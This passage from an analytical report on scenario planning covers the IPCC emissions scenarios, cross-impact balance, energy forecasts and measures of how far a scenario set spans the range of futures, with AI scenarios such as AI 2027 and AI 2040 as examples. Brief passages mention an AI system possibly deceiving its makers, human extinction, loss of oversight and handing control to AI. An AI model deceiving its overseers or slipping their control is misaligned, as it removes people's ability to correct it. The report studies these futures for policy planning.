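Scenario planning is supposed to counteract such habits by making people consider futures they would otherwise ignore. The evidence that it succeeds is thin and mixed. *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions* (Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues, 2014) reviewed the literature and found only three experiments on how scenarios affect managers' judgement, all with students. In one, MBA students became less certain after using scenarios and gave wider ranges for figures such as profit margins. In another, undergraduates who used scenarios became more confident in their forecasts for the next five decades than a control group. The third found that scenarios made people less sensitive to how a choice was framed.

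Phadnis and colleagues then ran workshops for US transport agencies with freight experts, including company executives and government planners. Participants judged whether an agency should invest in particular highways, rail lines and ports over the next 30 years. They spent the morning on one scenario and the afternoon hearing how the same investments had fared in the others. Between the first and last questionnaires, 55% of 343 judgements changed at a state transport department and nearly 70% of 285 changed at an ocean port, but average confidence at the port barely moved, from 0.811 to 0.814. Participants' support for an investment rose or fell depending on whether it proved useful in the scenario they had worked with. After seeing several scenarios, they also preferred more flexible ways of making the investments.

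The workshops had no control group, so a day of discussion alone might have changed some minds. But if the result holds, scenarios influence experienced people, and the influence depends on what the scenarios contain. Participants classed an investment as robust if it was useful in most or all of the scenarios and wasteful in none. One more scenario could have disqualified an investment they had classed as robust, and nobody could tell from their steady confidence whether a scenario was missing.

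*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports a study with a stronger design, which randomly assigned forecasters to scenario training, probability training or no training. The scenario module took about 45 minutes and taught people to generate new futures, consider more possibilities and use decision trees. Scenario training made forecasts more accurate, but probability training, which covered past frequencies and averaging estimates, improved them more. Among people who worked alone, the average error in the first week of a question was 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training, on a scale from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible).

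That is good evidence that practice with alternative futures can sharpen judgement. But the questions stayed open for only about three months on average, and each came with a list of possible answers, so the tournament didn't test whether people notice an answer missing from the list.

### Futures that look contradictory

Once a team has chosen a future, it has to turn it into a story in which events have causes and the parts agree with one another. In *How to improve scenario analysis as a strategic management tool?*, Postma and Liebl (2005) take Shell's approach as their main example and argue that these requirements tend to exclude futures in which a trend and its opposite continue side by side.

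Futures that combine seemingly opposite outcomes are common enough in history. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear missiles, and both went on adding warheads. A planner in 1970 who had to choose between "arms control" and "arms race" would have missed this combination.

Both test futures contain a tension of this sort. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer while losing influence. In a lasting stalemate, rival powers compete hard but also hold back. A writer who tries to make everything fit will be tempted to remove the tension. They might make the richer public more powerful too, or make people poorer as they lose influence, and they might end the rivalry with a war or a treaty. These changes make the stories easier to follow, but the stories then describe different futures.

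Planners can't drop the demand for consistency. If a writer can combine any events, readers learn nothing about causes, which was Wack's complaint about scenario sets that varied only the oil price.

However, two trends can be in tension without contradicting each other. AI can't replace most accountants in a country while most of them keep doing the same work, but it can replace most accountants in large firms while small firms hire more of them. Apparent contradictions often disappear once the writer says who, where and when. A team could reasonably keep a pair of opposing trends if somebody can explain what sustains both. Ritchey recommends a middle verdict for pairs that are possible but awkward, which would keep them on the list until somebody has tried to explain them.

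### AI 2027 and AI 2040

The AI Futures Project, a small group of forecasters led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, writes long, very detailed scenarios instead of several short ones. Its *AI 2040* and that report's predecessor, *AI 2027*, take the story form further than any of the sets described so far.

*AI 2027* appeared in April 2025 and follows a race between a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival. Its team wrote the story forwards, one period at a time, by asking what would probably happen next, then threw the draft away and started again. The team also ran tabletop exercises, in which people play governments and companies, and collected comments from more than 100 people. The team's first ending was human extinction. It then wrote a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point, in which the leading company slows down but a few people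 end up with enormous power.

*AI 2040: Plan A*, from July 2026, describes what the AI Futures Project wants to happen. In 2029 the United States and China agree not to race to superintelligence, delaying its arrival from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and countries deliberately make sure they can destroy one another's AI computing power. The team calls the scenario "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction", but it does intend the plan's effects as predictions.

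In the post that announced the scenario, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) say they included so much detail to work things out step by step and not rely on "high-level abstractions like doom or utopia". A quadrant of a two-axis matrix can't show how one event would lead to the next. One reader of the post replied that courses and predictions about AI had always left this out, and that the scenario finally mapped it.

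But a long story needs a central actor, a turning point and an ending, which both test futures lack. The turning point in *AI 2027* is a committee's vote about whether to keep using an AI system that may be deceiving its makers. In *AI 2040*, it is a deal between two governments, and the story ends with people handing control to AI.

A detailed storyline also covers very little of the range of futures, even if every step is sensible. If a story has five forks and follows a branch with a 60% chance at each one, the chance of the whole path is 0.6⁵, or about 8%. A second ending adds another path, but both paths follow the same earlier branches.

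Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a firm date, though the team never claimed certainty. Kokotajlo has since had to explain that the forecasts were probability distributions spread over several years. His median date for AGI was 2028, and his co-author Eli Lifland's was 2030 or later.

### Testing a policy by writing it out

The AI Futures Project defends writing scenarios with "scenario scrutiny", the idea that anyone with a policy proposal should try to write a detailed, plausible story in which it succeeds. The team thinks most AI proposals fail this test, because the writer finds that success is less likely than it seemed or that the policy has unpleasant side effects. Advocates rarely try it, since it exposes weaknesses in their own ideas, and doing it for a rival's ideas is a lot of work for little gain. The team accepts that a policy's effects in a world close to superhuman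 AI are immensely hard to predict, but points out that the US military still finds it worthwhile to game out a war over Taiwan. It also asks critics to compare Plan A with other existing plans rather than with a pleasant fantasy in which nobody has to make hard choices.

This is a good argument for detail. Someone who recommends an international agreement in one sentence doesn't have to explain how inspectors would find a hidden data centre. Plan A comes with supplements on verification and covert AI projects.

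Scenario scrutiny checks whether a plan can work along one path, unlike a stress test, which checks whether it survives several. The AI Futures Project compares Plan A with four alternatives, but these represent the main ways the United States could respond, so they differ mostly in what the country decides and much less in the circumstances it might face.

A reader commenting on the announcement by Kokotajlo and colleagues points out a missing possibility, that the US government simply takes over the AI companies. The reader argues that the government would have strong political motives to do so and could use existing emergency powers. Whether or not a takeover is likely, the possibility matters because the plan relies on dozens of companies working in the open.

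Another critic, whom the project paid to find fault with the scenario, argues that it is an optimistic forecast, something between a prediction and a recommendation. Readers can't tell which events the team wants, which it merely accepts and which it included for realism. For example, the handover of control to AI in 2040 could be the best outcome the team can imagine, the most realistic of the good outcomes, or the one people could most easily be persuaded to aim for. The critic would prefer a much slower handover and advised the team to remove every date after the deal.

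Defenders answer that the supplements discuss how desirable and how plausible the policies are, and that one supplement covers the handover. This helps readers who open the supplements, but many more will remember only the title. The team's own rule, that the plan is a recommendation and its effects are predictions, doesn't settle whether the handover is recommended or predicted, because it is both an effect of the plan and a choice that people in the story make.

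Confusing forecasts with recommendations makes omissions harder to interpret. If a slower handover is missing, the writers presumably thought it unlikely if they were forecasting, but may have thought it undesirable if they were recommending. An official who can't tell which reason applies doesn't know whether to prepare for one.

The same critic objects that the story treats a race between the United States and China as natural. AI might instead cause so much political trouble inside both countries that their leaders become cautious, while the AI industry gradually accumulates power over 10 or 20 years. The critic also says the team too readily accepts that AI will improve very suddenly. Kokotajlo has some sympathy with the criticisms but rejects this last one, citing the largely accurate forecasts he has published since 2021. A good record is a reason to take his main storyline seriously,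 but it is weaker evidence about the futures the storyline leaves out, because a forecaster can be right about the pace of AI and still miss how politics responds to it.

### Futures that outlast the story

The UK, OECD and Anthropic scenarios all stop in 2030. A horizon that short can remove a slow future without anyone judging it implausible.

A hypothetical benefits agency has 10,000 officials who can decide claims without AI. From 2026, AI does more and more of the work. Each year a tenth of these officials retire or leave, and the agency doesn't replace them. It needs at least 2,000 of them to run a basic service by hand and train successors.

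| Year | Officials who can work without AI | Could the agency go back? |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 2030 | 6,561 | Yes, with longer waits and some hiring |
| 2041 | 2,059 | Only just |
| 2045 | 1,351 | No, because too few remain to run the service or train others |

The agency loses the same proportion of these officials every year and drops below its minimum in 2042 without any decision or crisis. A scenario that ended in 2030 would show quicker decisions, lower costs and a comfortable reserve of skilled staff, so a policy of not replacing officials would pass a stress test against it. By 2045, rebuilding the service would take a long and expensive effort, and citizens who objected to how the AI treated them would have little to threaten the agency with. Gradual disempowerment, as Kulveit and colleagues describe it, would involve many such processes at once.

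Ending the stories early makes sense because AI changes fast and a story set in 2045 would involve a lot of guesswork. But the right horizon also depends on how long a decision's consequences last. Phadnis and colleagues asked about 30 years because ports and railways take years to build and stay in use long afterwards. The consequences of a decision to stop training people can last just as long.

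A team could deal with this problem and still keep its stories short by listing, for each scenario, the changes already under way in 2030 that would become hard to undo by 2045 if they continued at the same rate. The team wouldn't need to forecast what AI can do in 2045, but somebody would have to measure the changes. The benefits agency, for instance, would have to start counting the officials who can still decide a claim without AI.

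## What climate and energy scenario sets left out, and how it was found

Climate researchers write scenarios that run to 2100, and energy planners have published long-range forecasts for decades. Some of the years they covered have now passed, so researchers can compare the scenarios and forecasts with what happened. Researchers have also searched the sets for futures the writers missed. They have found several gaps, and one extreme scenario that got too much attention.

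### The IPCC's four families

In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, published *Emissions Scenarios*, a set of 40 scenarios for estimating future greenhouse gas emissions. The scenarios are grouped into four families, each with its own storyline, which several modelling teams turned into numbers. The families differ roughly along two axes.

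| | More economic | More environmental |
|---|---|---|
| **More global** | A1: very rapid economic growth, low population growth, new technology that spreads quickly | B1: the same low population growth, with a shift towards services, information and clean technology |
| **More regional** | A2: self-reliant regions, high population growth, slower technological change | B2: local solutions, moderate population growth, intermediate economic development |

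The writing team put up "considerable resistance" to such a simple classification, and the IPCC offers the axes only as an illustration. The A1 family also splits into four groups by energy source: coal (A1C), oil and gas (A1G), non-fossil sources (A1T) and a balance of sources (A1B). Energy technology is therefore a third factor, but it varies systematically in only one of the four quadrants.

The set leaves out two kinds of future on purpose. No storyline includes new policies to limit emissions, because the team's instructions ruled them out. The set also excludes catastrophes, such as economic or environmental collapse. The IPCC names about a dozen published examples and explains that emissions in such a world might well be low, but people would have more immediate problems.

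Because the IPCC states both exclusions specifically, neither is a blind spot for anyone who reads that far. The reason for excluding collapse is also sound for estimating how much carbon dioxide people will emit. But the IPCC offered the same storylines to researchers who study how societies could adapt to climate change, and the exclusion suited them much less, because a drought does the most harm in a country that is already collapsing.

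### What governments changed

A baseline scenario shows what would happen without new climate policy. The IPCC had one baseline in 1990, six in 1992 and six in 2000. *Why six baseline scenarios?* (Girod, 2006), a thesis at ETH Zurich, investigated the increase by interviewing authors, reading the archive of review comments and comparing the set with 75 baselines from other studies. No new scientific finding explained the increase. Girod attributes it to requests from governments and to a loose definition of "no climate policy".

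The original recommendation for the 2000 set was to use at least four scenarios, one from each family. The United States asked for seven, to emphasise technology. Saudi Arabia objected that the A1 family had two groups based on fossil fuels and only one based on alternatives, and it proposed merging the coal group with the oil and gas group. According to the IPCC, governments combined the two into one "fossil intensive" group, A1FI, at a session in Kathmandu in March 2000. They also gave one scenario from A1FI and one from A1T the same status as the original four, making six. Girod notes that approval required consensus and that only the United States and Saudi Arabia had threatened to reject the report.

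The full report kept the coal group separate from the oil and gas group, but the summary for policymakers combined them. An official who read only the summary would not have known that the full report had treated them as distinct futures.

Politics also shaped the set in less obvious ways. The scenarios could not include climate policy because some countries insisted that nobody had yet agreed on targets for cutting emissions. The families have letters and numbers instead of names partly because the authors expected governments to argue over names. Girod thinks this misled users. If B1 had been called "sustainability", they would have seen that it depends on deliberate policies, even if the story doesn't call them climate policies. A1T has the same problem, so in Girod's view the lowest emissions in the set are too low for a world without climate policy.

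The authors kept some control, because they had to confirm that every change to the summary agreed with the full report. They also wanted an even number of scenarios so that users couldn't treat the middle one as the forecast. The United States also used the review to ask for a clearer account of the policies the scenarios assumed, so not all of its influence went towards hiding those policies.

### How cross-impact balance works

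Girod's evidence came from people and documents. Researchers can also examine a set by checking whether the assumptions in each scenario support one another. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) sets out the mathematics of a method for doing this. Cross-impact balance adds up how strongly the levels in a combination promote or hinder one another, whereas morphological analysis rules out pairs of levels.

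Experts score how strongly each level of one factor favours or hinders each level of every other factor, usually on a scale from −3 to +3. For any combination of levels, the analyst adds up the scores that each level receives from the levels of the other factors. The combination is consistent if every level in it has the highest sum for its factor.

In symbols, zᵢ is the level that the combination assigns to factor i, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the score that level k of factor i gives to level l of factor j. The combination is consistent if, for every factor j and every level l of that factor,

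Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

The left side is the sum for the level in the combination, and the right side is the sum for any level that could replace it. Ties count as consistent.

An invented example has three factors: reliance on AI (low or high), human oversight of AI (kept or lapsed) and rivalry between states (mild or intense). Suppose experts give these scores.

| This level | favours this level | Score |
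|---|---|---|
| High reliance | Lapsed oversight | 2 |
| Low reliance | Kept oversight | 2 |
| Lapsed oversight | High reliance | 2 |
| Kept oversight | Low reliance | 1 |
| Intense rivalry | High reliance | 2 |
| Mild rivalry | Low reliance | 1 |
| High reliance | Intense rivalry | 1 |
| Low reliance | Mild rivalry | 1 |

The opposite level always gets the same score with the opposite sign, so high reliance gives kept oversight a score of −2. Oversight and rivalry have no direct effect on each other.

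The combination of high reliance, lapsed oversight and mild rivalry fails because intense rivalry is favoured over mild. High reliance gets +2 from lapsed oversight and −1 from mild rivalry, for a sum of +1. Low reliance would get −1, so high reliance is favoured. Lapsed oversight gets +2 from high reliance, so it is favoured too. But high reliance gives mild rivalry −1 and intense rivalry +1.

The next table gives the sums for all eight combinations. Because opposite levels have opposite sums, a combination is consistent when none of its three sums is negative.

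| Reliance | Oversight | Rivalry | Sum for reliance | Sum for oversight | Sum for rivalry | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Lapsed | Intense | +4 | +2 | +1 | Yes |
| High | Lapsed | Mild | +1 | +2 | −1 | No |
| High | Kept | Intense | +1 | −2 | +1 | No |
| High | Kept | Mild | −2 | −2 | −1 | No |
| Low | Lapsed | Intense | −4 | −2 | −1 | No |
| Low | Lapsed | Mild | −1 | −2 | +1 | No |
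| Low | Kept | Intense | −1 | +2 | −1 | No |
| Low | Kept | Mild | +2 | +2 | +1 | Yes |

The two remaining combinations are a tense world that relies on AI without overseeing it and a calm world that relies little on AI and oversees it well. A team that wrote only these two scenarios would link the loss of oversight to international rivalry.

Suppose another expert thinks that reliance on AI has no effect on rivalry. Every sum in the rivalry column then becomes zero, and a third combination becomes consistent, with high reliance, lapsed oversight and mild rivalry. In this future, people stop overseeing AI even without an arms race. A single judgment determines whether the set includes this future, and the first experts gave that judgment the smallest possible score.

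### What a failed combination means

The method usually rejects most combinations. Weimer-Jehle gives the example of five people who influence one another's opinions and can each agree, disagree or be indifferent. Only 2 of the 243 combinations are consistent. An analyst can relax the test by measuring how badly each combination fails and accepting the near misses. In the AI example, the calm world without oversight fails by 2 points, because mild rivalry scores −1 and intense rivalry +1. Low reliance with kept oversight and intense rivalry also fails by 2, while the other four inconsistent combinations fail by 4 or 8. Keeping the two near misses would double the number of futures under consideration.

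A combination that fails the check is also unstable rather than impossible. Weimer-Jehle shows how to trace what it changes into by moving each misplaced factor to its favoured level and repeating the check. In the calm world without oversight, this makes rivalry intense, which produces the first combination in the table. The scores don't show whether the change takes a month or thirty years, and if it takes thirty, a government has to live in the "inconsistent" world for all that time.

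Of the two test futures, a lasting stalemate is suited to a consistency test because by definition it has to sustain itself. Gradual disempowerment is a process, and its early stages, when people still have leverage but are losing it, might fail the test even if the end state passes. One remedy is to add time to the method. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) does this with many random simulations, each producing a linked sequence of scenarios from 2025 to 2050.

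### The missing carbon

*Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios* (Schweizer and Kriegler, 2012) applied cross-impact balance to the IPCC's scenario set. The IPCC had treated its four storylines as equally possible, but they varied widely in consistency. The set also under-represented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

Schweizer seems to describe an earlier stage of this work in the *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*. Some highly carbon-intensive futures, whose emissions might exceed any in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent, and this result held up well when Schweizer changed the scores. The low-emission A1T scenarios, by contrast, became much more consistent once Schweizer increased the influence of global environmental policy.

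That fits Girod's conclusion, from interviews and archives, that A1T implicitly relies on policy. Two very different methods therefore suggest that the set's emissions were on the low side for a world that was supposed to have no climate policy. Schweizer adds that actual emissions had recently tracked the highest rates the IPCC considered, although a few years of data are weak evidence about emissions over a century.

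The IPCC did include a high-carbon future, the fossil-intensive A1FI, but not the variety of high-carbon futures that the analysis found consistent. The merger in Kathmandu had reduced that variety further in the summary.

### One and a half million combinations

In the 2010s, climate researchers replaced the IPCC's scenario families with five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). These also have two axes: how hard it would be for society to cut emissions and how hard it would be to adapt to climate change.

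| Pathway | Cutting emissions | Adapting |
|---|---|---|
| SSP1 | Easier | Easier |
| SSP2 | Medium | Medium |
| SSP3 | Harder | Harder |
| SSP4 | Easier | Harder |
| SSP5 | Harder | Easier |

These axes measure how difficult two tasks would be, but not what makes them difficult. Many combinations of population, income and government could put a society in the same corner, so scenario writers have to choose which one to describe.

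While the pathways were still being prepared, Schweizer and O'Neill used cross-impact balance to look for suitable mixtures. A survey of 25 experts helped them choose 13 factors, including income per person, water scarcity and quality of governance. Each factor had three levels, which gave 1,594,323 (3¹³) possible combinations. The scoring required 1,404 judgments, which the team divided among 19 experts according to their fields. A computer then ranked every combination by consistency, and the team studied the 1,000 most consistent.

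All five types of pathway appeared among the 1,000, but not equally often. In 850, the two difficulties were both low, both medium or both high. Only 150 fell into the SSP4 and SSP5 corners, where one task is hard and the other easy. This suggests that writers relying on intuition would find the mixed corners harder to fill. It doesn't prove that those corners are unlikely, because the counts depend on how the team weighted the factors and where it drew the boundaries.

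Experts in the survey had listed a society's capacity for innovation as something that helps it adapt, but in SSP4, one panel's scores unexpectedly showed innovation mainly helping to cut emissions. Under poor governance, a society could develop clean energy and still leave many people poor and exposed to climate damage. A second panel's scores did not show the same pattern, so this is an idea for a scenario story, not an established result.

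Both panels agreed that governance mattered a great deal. Climate-economy models often have no variable for it, so a team that built its scenario set from model runs alone would probably have missed its importance. AI scenarios have a similar problem with people's influence over institutions, which Korinek and colleagues' economic model leaves out.

### Energy demand that almost nobody expected

In the 1970s, American forecasters made dozens of projections of the country's energy use in 2000. *What Can History Teach Us?* (Craig, Gadgil and Koomey, 2002) plots them on a chart with the actual figure, 105 exajoules, which was at the very bottom of the range and lower than almost every forecaster had thought plausible. One exception was a scenario by the energy analyst Amory Lovins. Schweizer cites an estimate that past long-term forecasts of US energy demand were nearly 75% too high on average.

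Most forecasters did not foresee that the economy would respond to the oil shocks by using energy more efficiently. A planner who collected all their forecasts would have had dozens of futures to test a power plant against, but the plant would have been needed in almost all of them, and adding more forecasts of the same kind would not have helped.

Craig and colleagues point out that a forecast can also be wrong because people heeded it. Warnings of soaring energy demand may have encouraged some of the savings that proved them wrong. But a useful set of scenarios would still have included a future in which those savings happened.

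British scenarios repeated the mistake a generation later. Gharde (2025), in *The promise and the proof*, reports on a review of more than 80 UK energy scenarios written between 2002 and 2009. Only one included energy demand as low as it later became. Most assumed coal plants would capture their carbon dioxide on a large scale by 2022, but the country closed its last coal plant without ever capturing carbon on that scale. In many, hydrogen also became a common fuel for transport and heating.

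Gharde works at the Tyndall Centre for Climate Change Research, which produced the scenarios that came closest on energy demand. He credits their method of working backwards from a desired future, whereas most of the others were built by looking for the cheapest path. One success among 80 could also be luck. But the British and American scenarios missed in the same direction, and in both countries efficiency was part of the reason. Better insulation and appliances reduce demand through millions of small changes, which scenario writers can overlook as easily as the small steps of gradual disempowerment.

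### The cheapest path and the real one

Many energy scenarios come from models that calculate the cheapest way to meet demand. The cheapest path may be a poor guide to what will happen, but a wrong projection alone doesn't show this, because the modellers may have guessed fuel prices badly. Trutnevyte (2016), in *Does cost optimization approximate the real-world energy transition?*, largely ruled out that explanation by modelling the British electricity system from 1990 to 2014 with historical data on demand and, where available, on costs.

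The real system cost between 9% and 23% more than the cheapest one, depending on the assumptions. Trutnevyte gives several reasons why this is unsurprising. The models assume a single planner, often one with perfect knowledge of the future, but a real electricity system has many companies, customers and officials who care about more than cost and may settle for what is good enough.

A gap of this size matters because some systems that cost slightly more don't resemble the cheapest one. Trutnevyte generated 500 alternatives within a cost limit for each of 500 sets of assumptions. Together with the cheapest solutions, that made 250,500 scenarios, from which Trutnevyte picked nine that differed as much as possible. An earlier paper, Trutnevyte (2014), looked ahead from 2010 to 2050 and found that allowing costs up to 17% above the minimum led to significantly different technologies. A set made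 only of cheapest paths leaves out all of these more expensive alternatives, even if it varies the price of gas and the growth of demand.

AI scenarios are similarly simplified when every company in them automates a task as soon as AI can do it more cheaply. The British result gives some reason to doubt this. If an electricity system can run at 9% or more above the minimum cost for 25 years, some institutions might keep human oversight at a similar extra cost. The comparison is limited because an AI company's customers can switch supplier more easily than a country can replace its power stations. Still, a set should include a future in which people keep paying for human involvement, as well as one in which competition eliminates it.

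### Growth in every storyline

None of the IPCC's storylines describes a society that deliberately stops pursuing economic growth. In the IPCC's summary of the set, growth is very high in all four A1 groups, high in B1 and medium in A2 and B2. Low or negative growth comes up only in the catastrophes that the set excludes. The SSPs likewise assume that the world economy keeps growing. Both sets therefore leave out a future that post-growth economists think possible, in which rich countries live well without further growth.

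The omission matters to climate policy because how fast a country must cut emissions per unit of output depends on how fast its economy grows. Suppose a country wants to cut its emissions by 80% in 50 years. If its economy grows by 2% a year, it will be about 2.7 times as large by then, so emissions per unit of output must fall by about 93%, or 5.1% a year. If the economy stays the same size, they must fall by 80%, or 3.2% a year. A policy that depends on rapid technical progress could therefore fail if the economy grows but succeed if it doesn't, while one that relies on rising tax revenue might work only with growth.

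Whether leaving out futures with little or no growth is a blind spot depends mainly on how plausible they are. Critics can reasonably say that voters rarely choose to end growth and that poor countries need it. But growth in rich countries could also stay close to zero without anyone choosing it, because populations age or productivity stalls. The IPCC's explanation for excluding collapse doesn't apply to a stable society with a flat economy, and readers would not learn of this gap from its warning about catastrophes.

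The two axes made the gap easy to miss. The environment comes first in both B1 and B2, so the "environmental" half of the grid looked full. Someone working from Dator's story types would have been more likely to notice the gap, since one type, discipline, is about people organising their lives around limits.

### Too much of one extreme

A set can include a suitable range of futures and still mislead if its users keep choosing the same one. Climate modellers use a standard set of greenhouse gas pathways. The highest, RCP8.5, is named for the 8.5 watts per square metre of extra heating it reaches in 2100. Its designers intended it as a high-end case, but many studies of climate damage used it as "business as usual", meaning what would happen if governments adopted no new climate policies.

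Modellers had a legitimate scientific reason for using RCP8.5. Strong warming stands out from natural variation, which makes its effects easier to study. Problems arose when readers took the results as a forecast. RCP8.5 requires an enormous expansion of coal, and Ritchie and Dowlatabadi (2016), in *The 1,000 GtC Coal Question*, ask whether such high coal use is plausible. Cheap solar and wind power have since made it look less plausible.

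This is compatible with the finding that the IPCC's set had too few carbon-intensive futures, because a future can be consistent, meaning that its parts support one another, and still be unlikely. Experts' scores also become outdated, and those behind the analysis of the IPCC's set are from around 2010, before much of the fall in solar prices. A planner could reasonably want a variety of high-carbon futures in the set and also object when researchers treat the most extreme one as the default.

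AI policy could go wrong in the same way if most UK departments tested their plans only against the scenarios with more capable AI, as the health department did. The government would then be poorly prepared for a decade of slow AI progress, even though its published scenarios include one.

### What carries over to AI

Past energy scenarios suggest that counting scenarios is a poor way to judge a set. The 80 British energy scenarios mostly failed in the same ways because they shared assumptions about technology and demand. AI scenario sets can be checked for the same problem by looking for anything that stays the same in every scenario. In the UK AI set, for example, every scenario assumes that no public backlash has prevented the events it describes.

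Girod could trace a merged scenario to the government that proposed it because the IPCC had kept its review comments. If AI scenario teams kept similar records, an outsider could learn whether a future was dropped because experts found it implausible or because a sponsor disliked it.

Cross-impact balance would also take little expert time. The earlier foreign ministry example, with six factors at two levels each, would need 120 scores, and experts in the SSP study gave 108 in an hour or less. The method might also be less likely to discard unusual futures than outright exclusion. The Centre for Future Generations removed every combination with escalating rivalry but no automated AI research. Under cross-impact balance, the lack of automated research could count strongly against rivalry, but the combination could still survive if enough other factors favoured rivalry.

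But the scores would rest on much less evidence. The SSP team could express 10 of its 13 factors in numbers, using data from bodies such as the United Nations and the World Bank. Nobody has comparable figures for people's leverage over institutions, or for how reliance on AI affects rivalry between states. The results would show what the experts' beliefs imply, but readers could mistake the results for measurements because the method produces exact numbers. A sensible precaution is to have separate panels score the factors, and to keep any future that is consistent under at least one panel's scores. AI-simulated panels could make this cheap, but models trained on much the same texts might share the same assumptions.

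Climate researchers can also compare a scenario with many others. Trutnevyte counts 30 climate-economy models behind one IPCC assessment, and Girod had 75 baselines to compare with the IPCC's. Researchers have few models of any kind for AI's future, and AI scenarios have no common output like tonnes of carbon dioxide, since one can end with a growth rate and another with a war.

Past data is also less useful for checking AI scenarios. The IAMC, a consortium of climate-economy modelling teams, checks its scenarios against historical data. For one set of emissions, a scenario fails if its figures for 2010, 2015, 2020 or 2025 are more than 20% off. AI has records of computing power, investment and test scores, but they are short, and tests stop being informative once AI systems get nearly everything right. Craig and colleagues repeat four conditions that must be met before anyone can have high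 confidence in a model's predictions. The system being modelled must be observable, its structure must stay the same over time, that structure must also hold when conditions left out of the model change, and there must be plenty of accurate data. Long-range energy models fail the two conditions about structure, and models of AI's future fail those and also have too little data.

AI teams can correct their assumptions about capability more quickly than energy researchers could correct theirs about demand. Energy researchers waited decades to find out that demand had fallen below their range, whereas AI overtook the OECD's lowest scenario within about a year of its evidence cut-off. Teams will not find out so quickly if they have left out gradual disempowerment, because its first years look like ordinary growth. Governments might test policies against a scenario set for twenty years before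 the data showed the omission.

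## Measuring how much of the range of futures a set spans

If nobody is likely to notice a missing future for twenty years, planners need a way to look for it when they publish a scenario set. Researchers have proposed several calculations that could help, some comparing what the scenarios assume and others comparing where they end.

### How far apart the scenarios are

*Systematic exploration of scenario spaces* (Carlsen, Eriksson and colleagues, 2016) describes two faults in the scenario sets that planners use to test whether a policy is robust. The faults are conservatism, when every scenario stays close to business as usual, and imbalance, when a team mixes cautious and extreme scenarios for no particular reason. The paper's remedy, scenario diversity analysis, starts from a list of factors and levels, as morphological analysis does. It then selects the set of feasible combinations that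 differ most from one another, whereas cross-impact balance evaluates each combination on its own.

To find that set, a planner needs a measure of distance between two combinations. The simplest is the number of factors on which they differ. The foreign ministry in the earlier example had six factors with two levels each, so two of its combinations can be up to six apart. In a set of four scenarios, the average distance between pairs can't exceed four, because each factor separates at most four of the six pairs. This happens when two scenarios have one level and two have the other.

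The ministry could reach that maximum with these four scenarios.

| | Speed | Concentration | Work | Leverage | Blocking | Relations between powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | Fast | One power ahead | AI replaces workers | People keep it | Rivals can block | Change sooner |
| **B** | Fast | Several level | AI assists workers | People lose it | Rivals cannot | Change sooner |
| **C** | Slow | One power ahead | AI assists workers | People lose it | Rivals can block | Same for ten years |
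| **D** | Slow | Several level | AI replaces workers | People keep it | Rivals cannot | Same for ten years |

Any two of these scenarios differ on exactly four factors, so no set of four is more diverse by this measure. Yet the set includes neither test future. AI replaces most workers in A and D, but people keep their influence in both. Several powers are evenly matched in B and D, but rivals can't stop a bid for dominance in either, so nothing keeps the balance stable.

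The average distance can also hide duplicates. Suppose the ministry wrote two identical scenarios and two more with the opposite level on every factor. Two of the six distances would be zero and the other four would be six, so the average would again be four. Checking the smallest distance in the set as well as the average would reveal the duplicates.

Carlsen and colleagues applied their method to the IPCC's storylines and found that they were not maximally diverse. This is a mild criticism, and the size of the shortfall matters more than the fact that there was one, because almost any set would fail this test unless its makers had tried to pass it. The IPCC's writers also had other aims, such as telling coherent stories.

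*Diversity in global environmental scenario sets* (Carlsen, Talebian and colleagues, 2024), a later study led from the Stockholm Environment Institute, was more favourable. It examined six major global sets and found their diversity relatively good. It also found that a larger set can cover more of the possible futures but may contain more redundancy. Scenarios in a larger set are more alike on average, even when they are chosen to be as different as possible. With the ministry's six factors, two scenarios can differ on all six, but the average distance is at most 4 in a set of four and 3.6 in a set of six.

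A diverse scenario set can still have a blind spot, as the ministry's four scenarios show. The search also considers only combinations the team judged feasible, so it can't restore a future the team wrongly discarded during screening.

### Covering every pair of levels

The ministry's set lacks gradual disempowerment because "AI replaces most workers" and "people lose influence" never occur in the same scenario. Software testers have a standard way to find this kind of gap. A program may have dozens of settings and fail only when two of them take particular values together. Testers can't try every combination, so they choose a small number of tests in which every pair of values occurs at least once. Mathematicians call such a list a covering array.

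Pair coverage is the share of all possible pairs of levels from two different factors that occur in at least one scenario. It can be calculated for any set of scenarios whose factors have known levels. Software testers use the same check. Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues (2011), in *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays*, point to evidence that most software errors come from interactions among only a few settings, though policies may fail for more complicated reasons.

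With k two-level factors, there are k(k − 1)/2 pairs of factors, each with four pairs of levels, for a total of 2k(k − 1) level pairs. The ministry's six factors have 60 level pairs, and its four scenarios contain 54 of them, or 90%, which is the most any four scenarios could contain. The six missing pairs include the one that defines gradual disempowerment in the rough version used here, and one of the pairs needed for a lasting stalemate (several evenly matched powers that can block one another). They also include the combination closest to the present, in which AI assists workers and people keep their influence.

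A theorem that several mathematicians proved independently around 1970 gives the smallest number of scenarios that can cover every pair. It is the smallest whole number n for which

C(n − 1, ⌈n/2⌉) ≥ k

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and ⌈n/2⌉ is half of n, rounded up. Five scenarios can cover every pair for C(4, 3) = 4 factors, and six can do so for C(5, 3) = 10.

| Two-level factors | Combinations | Level pairs | Fewest scenarios that cover every pair |
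|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 12 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 5 |
| 5 | 32 | 40 | 6 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 | 6 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 180 | 6 |
| 11 | 2,048 | 220 | 7 |

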